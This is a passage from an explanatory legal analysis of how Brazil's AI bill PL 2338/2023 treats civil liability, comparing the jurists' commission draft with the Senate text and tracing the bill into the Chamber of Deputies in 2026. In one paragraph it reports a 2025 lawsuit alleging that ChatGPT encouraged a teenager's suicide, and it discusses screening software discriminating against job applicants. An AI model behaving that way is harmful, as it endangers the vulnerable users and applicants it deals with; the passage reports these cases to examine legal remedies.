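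The commission's draft was the clearest for the applicant, because it listed candidate screening as high-risk. The applicant would still have had to show a harm that the law recognizes, and rejection alone is not one. But under strict liability, an applicant who showed that the software had discriminated would not have had to show that the employer should have noticed. The draft also required automatic logs and bias controls for high-risk systems, which would have left better evidence of what the software did.

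Under the Senate's text, the applicant has two ways to improve on ordinary fault. The first is to argue that automated screening is a risky activity, although Mulholland told the 2022 panel that courts seldom applied that clause. The second is article 37, which looks more promising because a person without access to the employer's software or records is a strong candidate for a reversed burden of proof. The claim would then work much as it does under presumed fault, which produced most of the gain in this example's invented figures, though writing the presumption into the law would have been simpler.

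### Criticism since the vote

Mulholland calls the move away from the jurists' draft a setback. In her view, the Senate's articles mostly repeat existing obligations, and so fail to deal with cases where several parties may have caused the harm and the chain of causes is unclear. She would judge causation partly by how likely a given system configuration is to produce that kind of harm, how foreseeable the risk was, and how much each firm contributed. She also thinks liability should do more to make companies manage risks before anyone is hurt.

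She now thinks it inadequate for the bill merely to refer to the Civil Code and the Consumer Code. In 2022 she told the commission that existing law had the necessary tools and that it would be harmful for the bill to touch liability, and the Senate came close to taking that advice. She objected then partly because the debate was immature, so she can consistently ask for more in the bill after four more years of debate. Her earlier confidence in the two codes is harder to reconcile with her current view.

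One of Mulholland's examples also shows the limits of the commission's scheme. In 2025 the parents of an American teenager sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. She considers causation the hardest issue in the case, since a chatbot's replies are probabilistic and suicide is a human act. Under either version of the bill, such a family in Brazil could probably sue under the Consumer Code without proving fault. The commission's two levels of liability would have changed little for them, because the levels only determined when fault matters, and the victim still had to prove causation. Article 37 might help them more, though a company could find it almost impossible to prove that months of conversation had no effect.

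Some scholars think the codes do not need supplementing. Mulholland cites Gustavo Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva, who argued in 2019 that new questions about AI do not necessarily call for new legal solutions, because courts can usually interpret existing rules to cover them. Gastaldo likewise saw no urgent need for new liability rules. This view is fairly convincing for consumers, but less so for the job applicant, who depends on a clause that courts have been slow to use.

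Medon has also returned to the subject in a chapter on liability in PL 2338/2023, subtitled "a retrospective and prospective analysis". It appears in the collection edited by Bioni and colleagues, which also includes a chapter by Schreiber on liability and AI in Brazilian law. Neither the subtitle nor Medon's membership of the commission is enough to tell whether he prefers the commission's scheme or the Senate's.

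### The bill in the Chamber

The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, whose president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee to examine it. Unlike PL 21/2020, PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so the senators will have the final say if the deputies change it. The deputies could restore the commission's two levels or the preference for fault-based liability, but either change would need the Senate's agreement.

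The liability chapter had not changed by May 2026, when Mulholland published her criticism of it. On 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report, that other business was blocking the voting agenda, and that Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first.

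A council that advises Congress on the media discussed another issue on 3 August 2026: whether AI companies should pay journalists and other producers for their content, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still the rapporteur on 25 August, during the election campaign, so the bill was still pending then. Until Congress passes it, the Civil Code and the Consumer Code govern liability claims, as they did before PL 21/2020.
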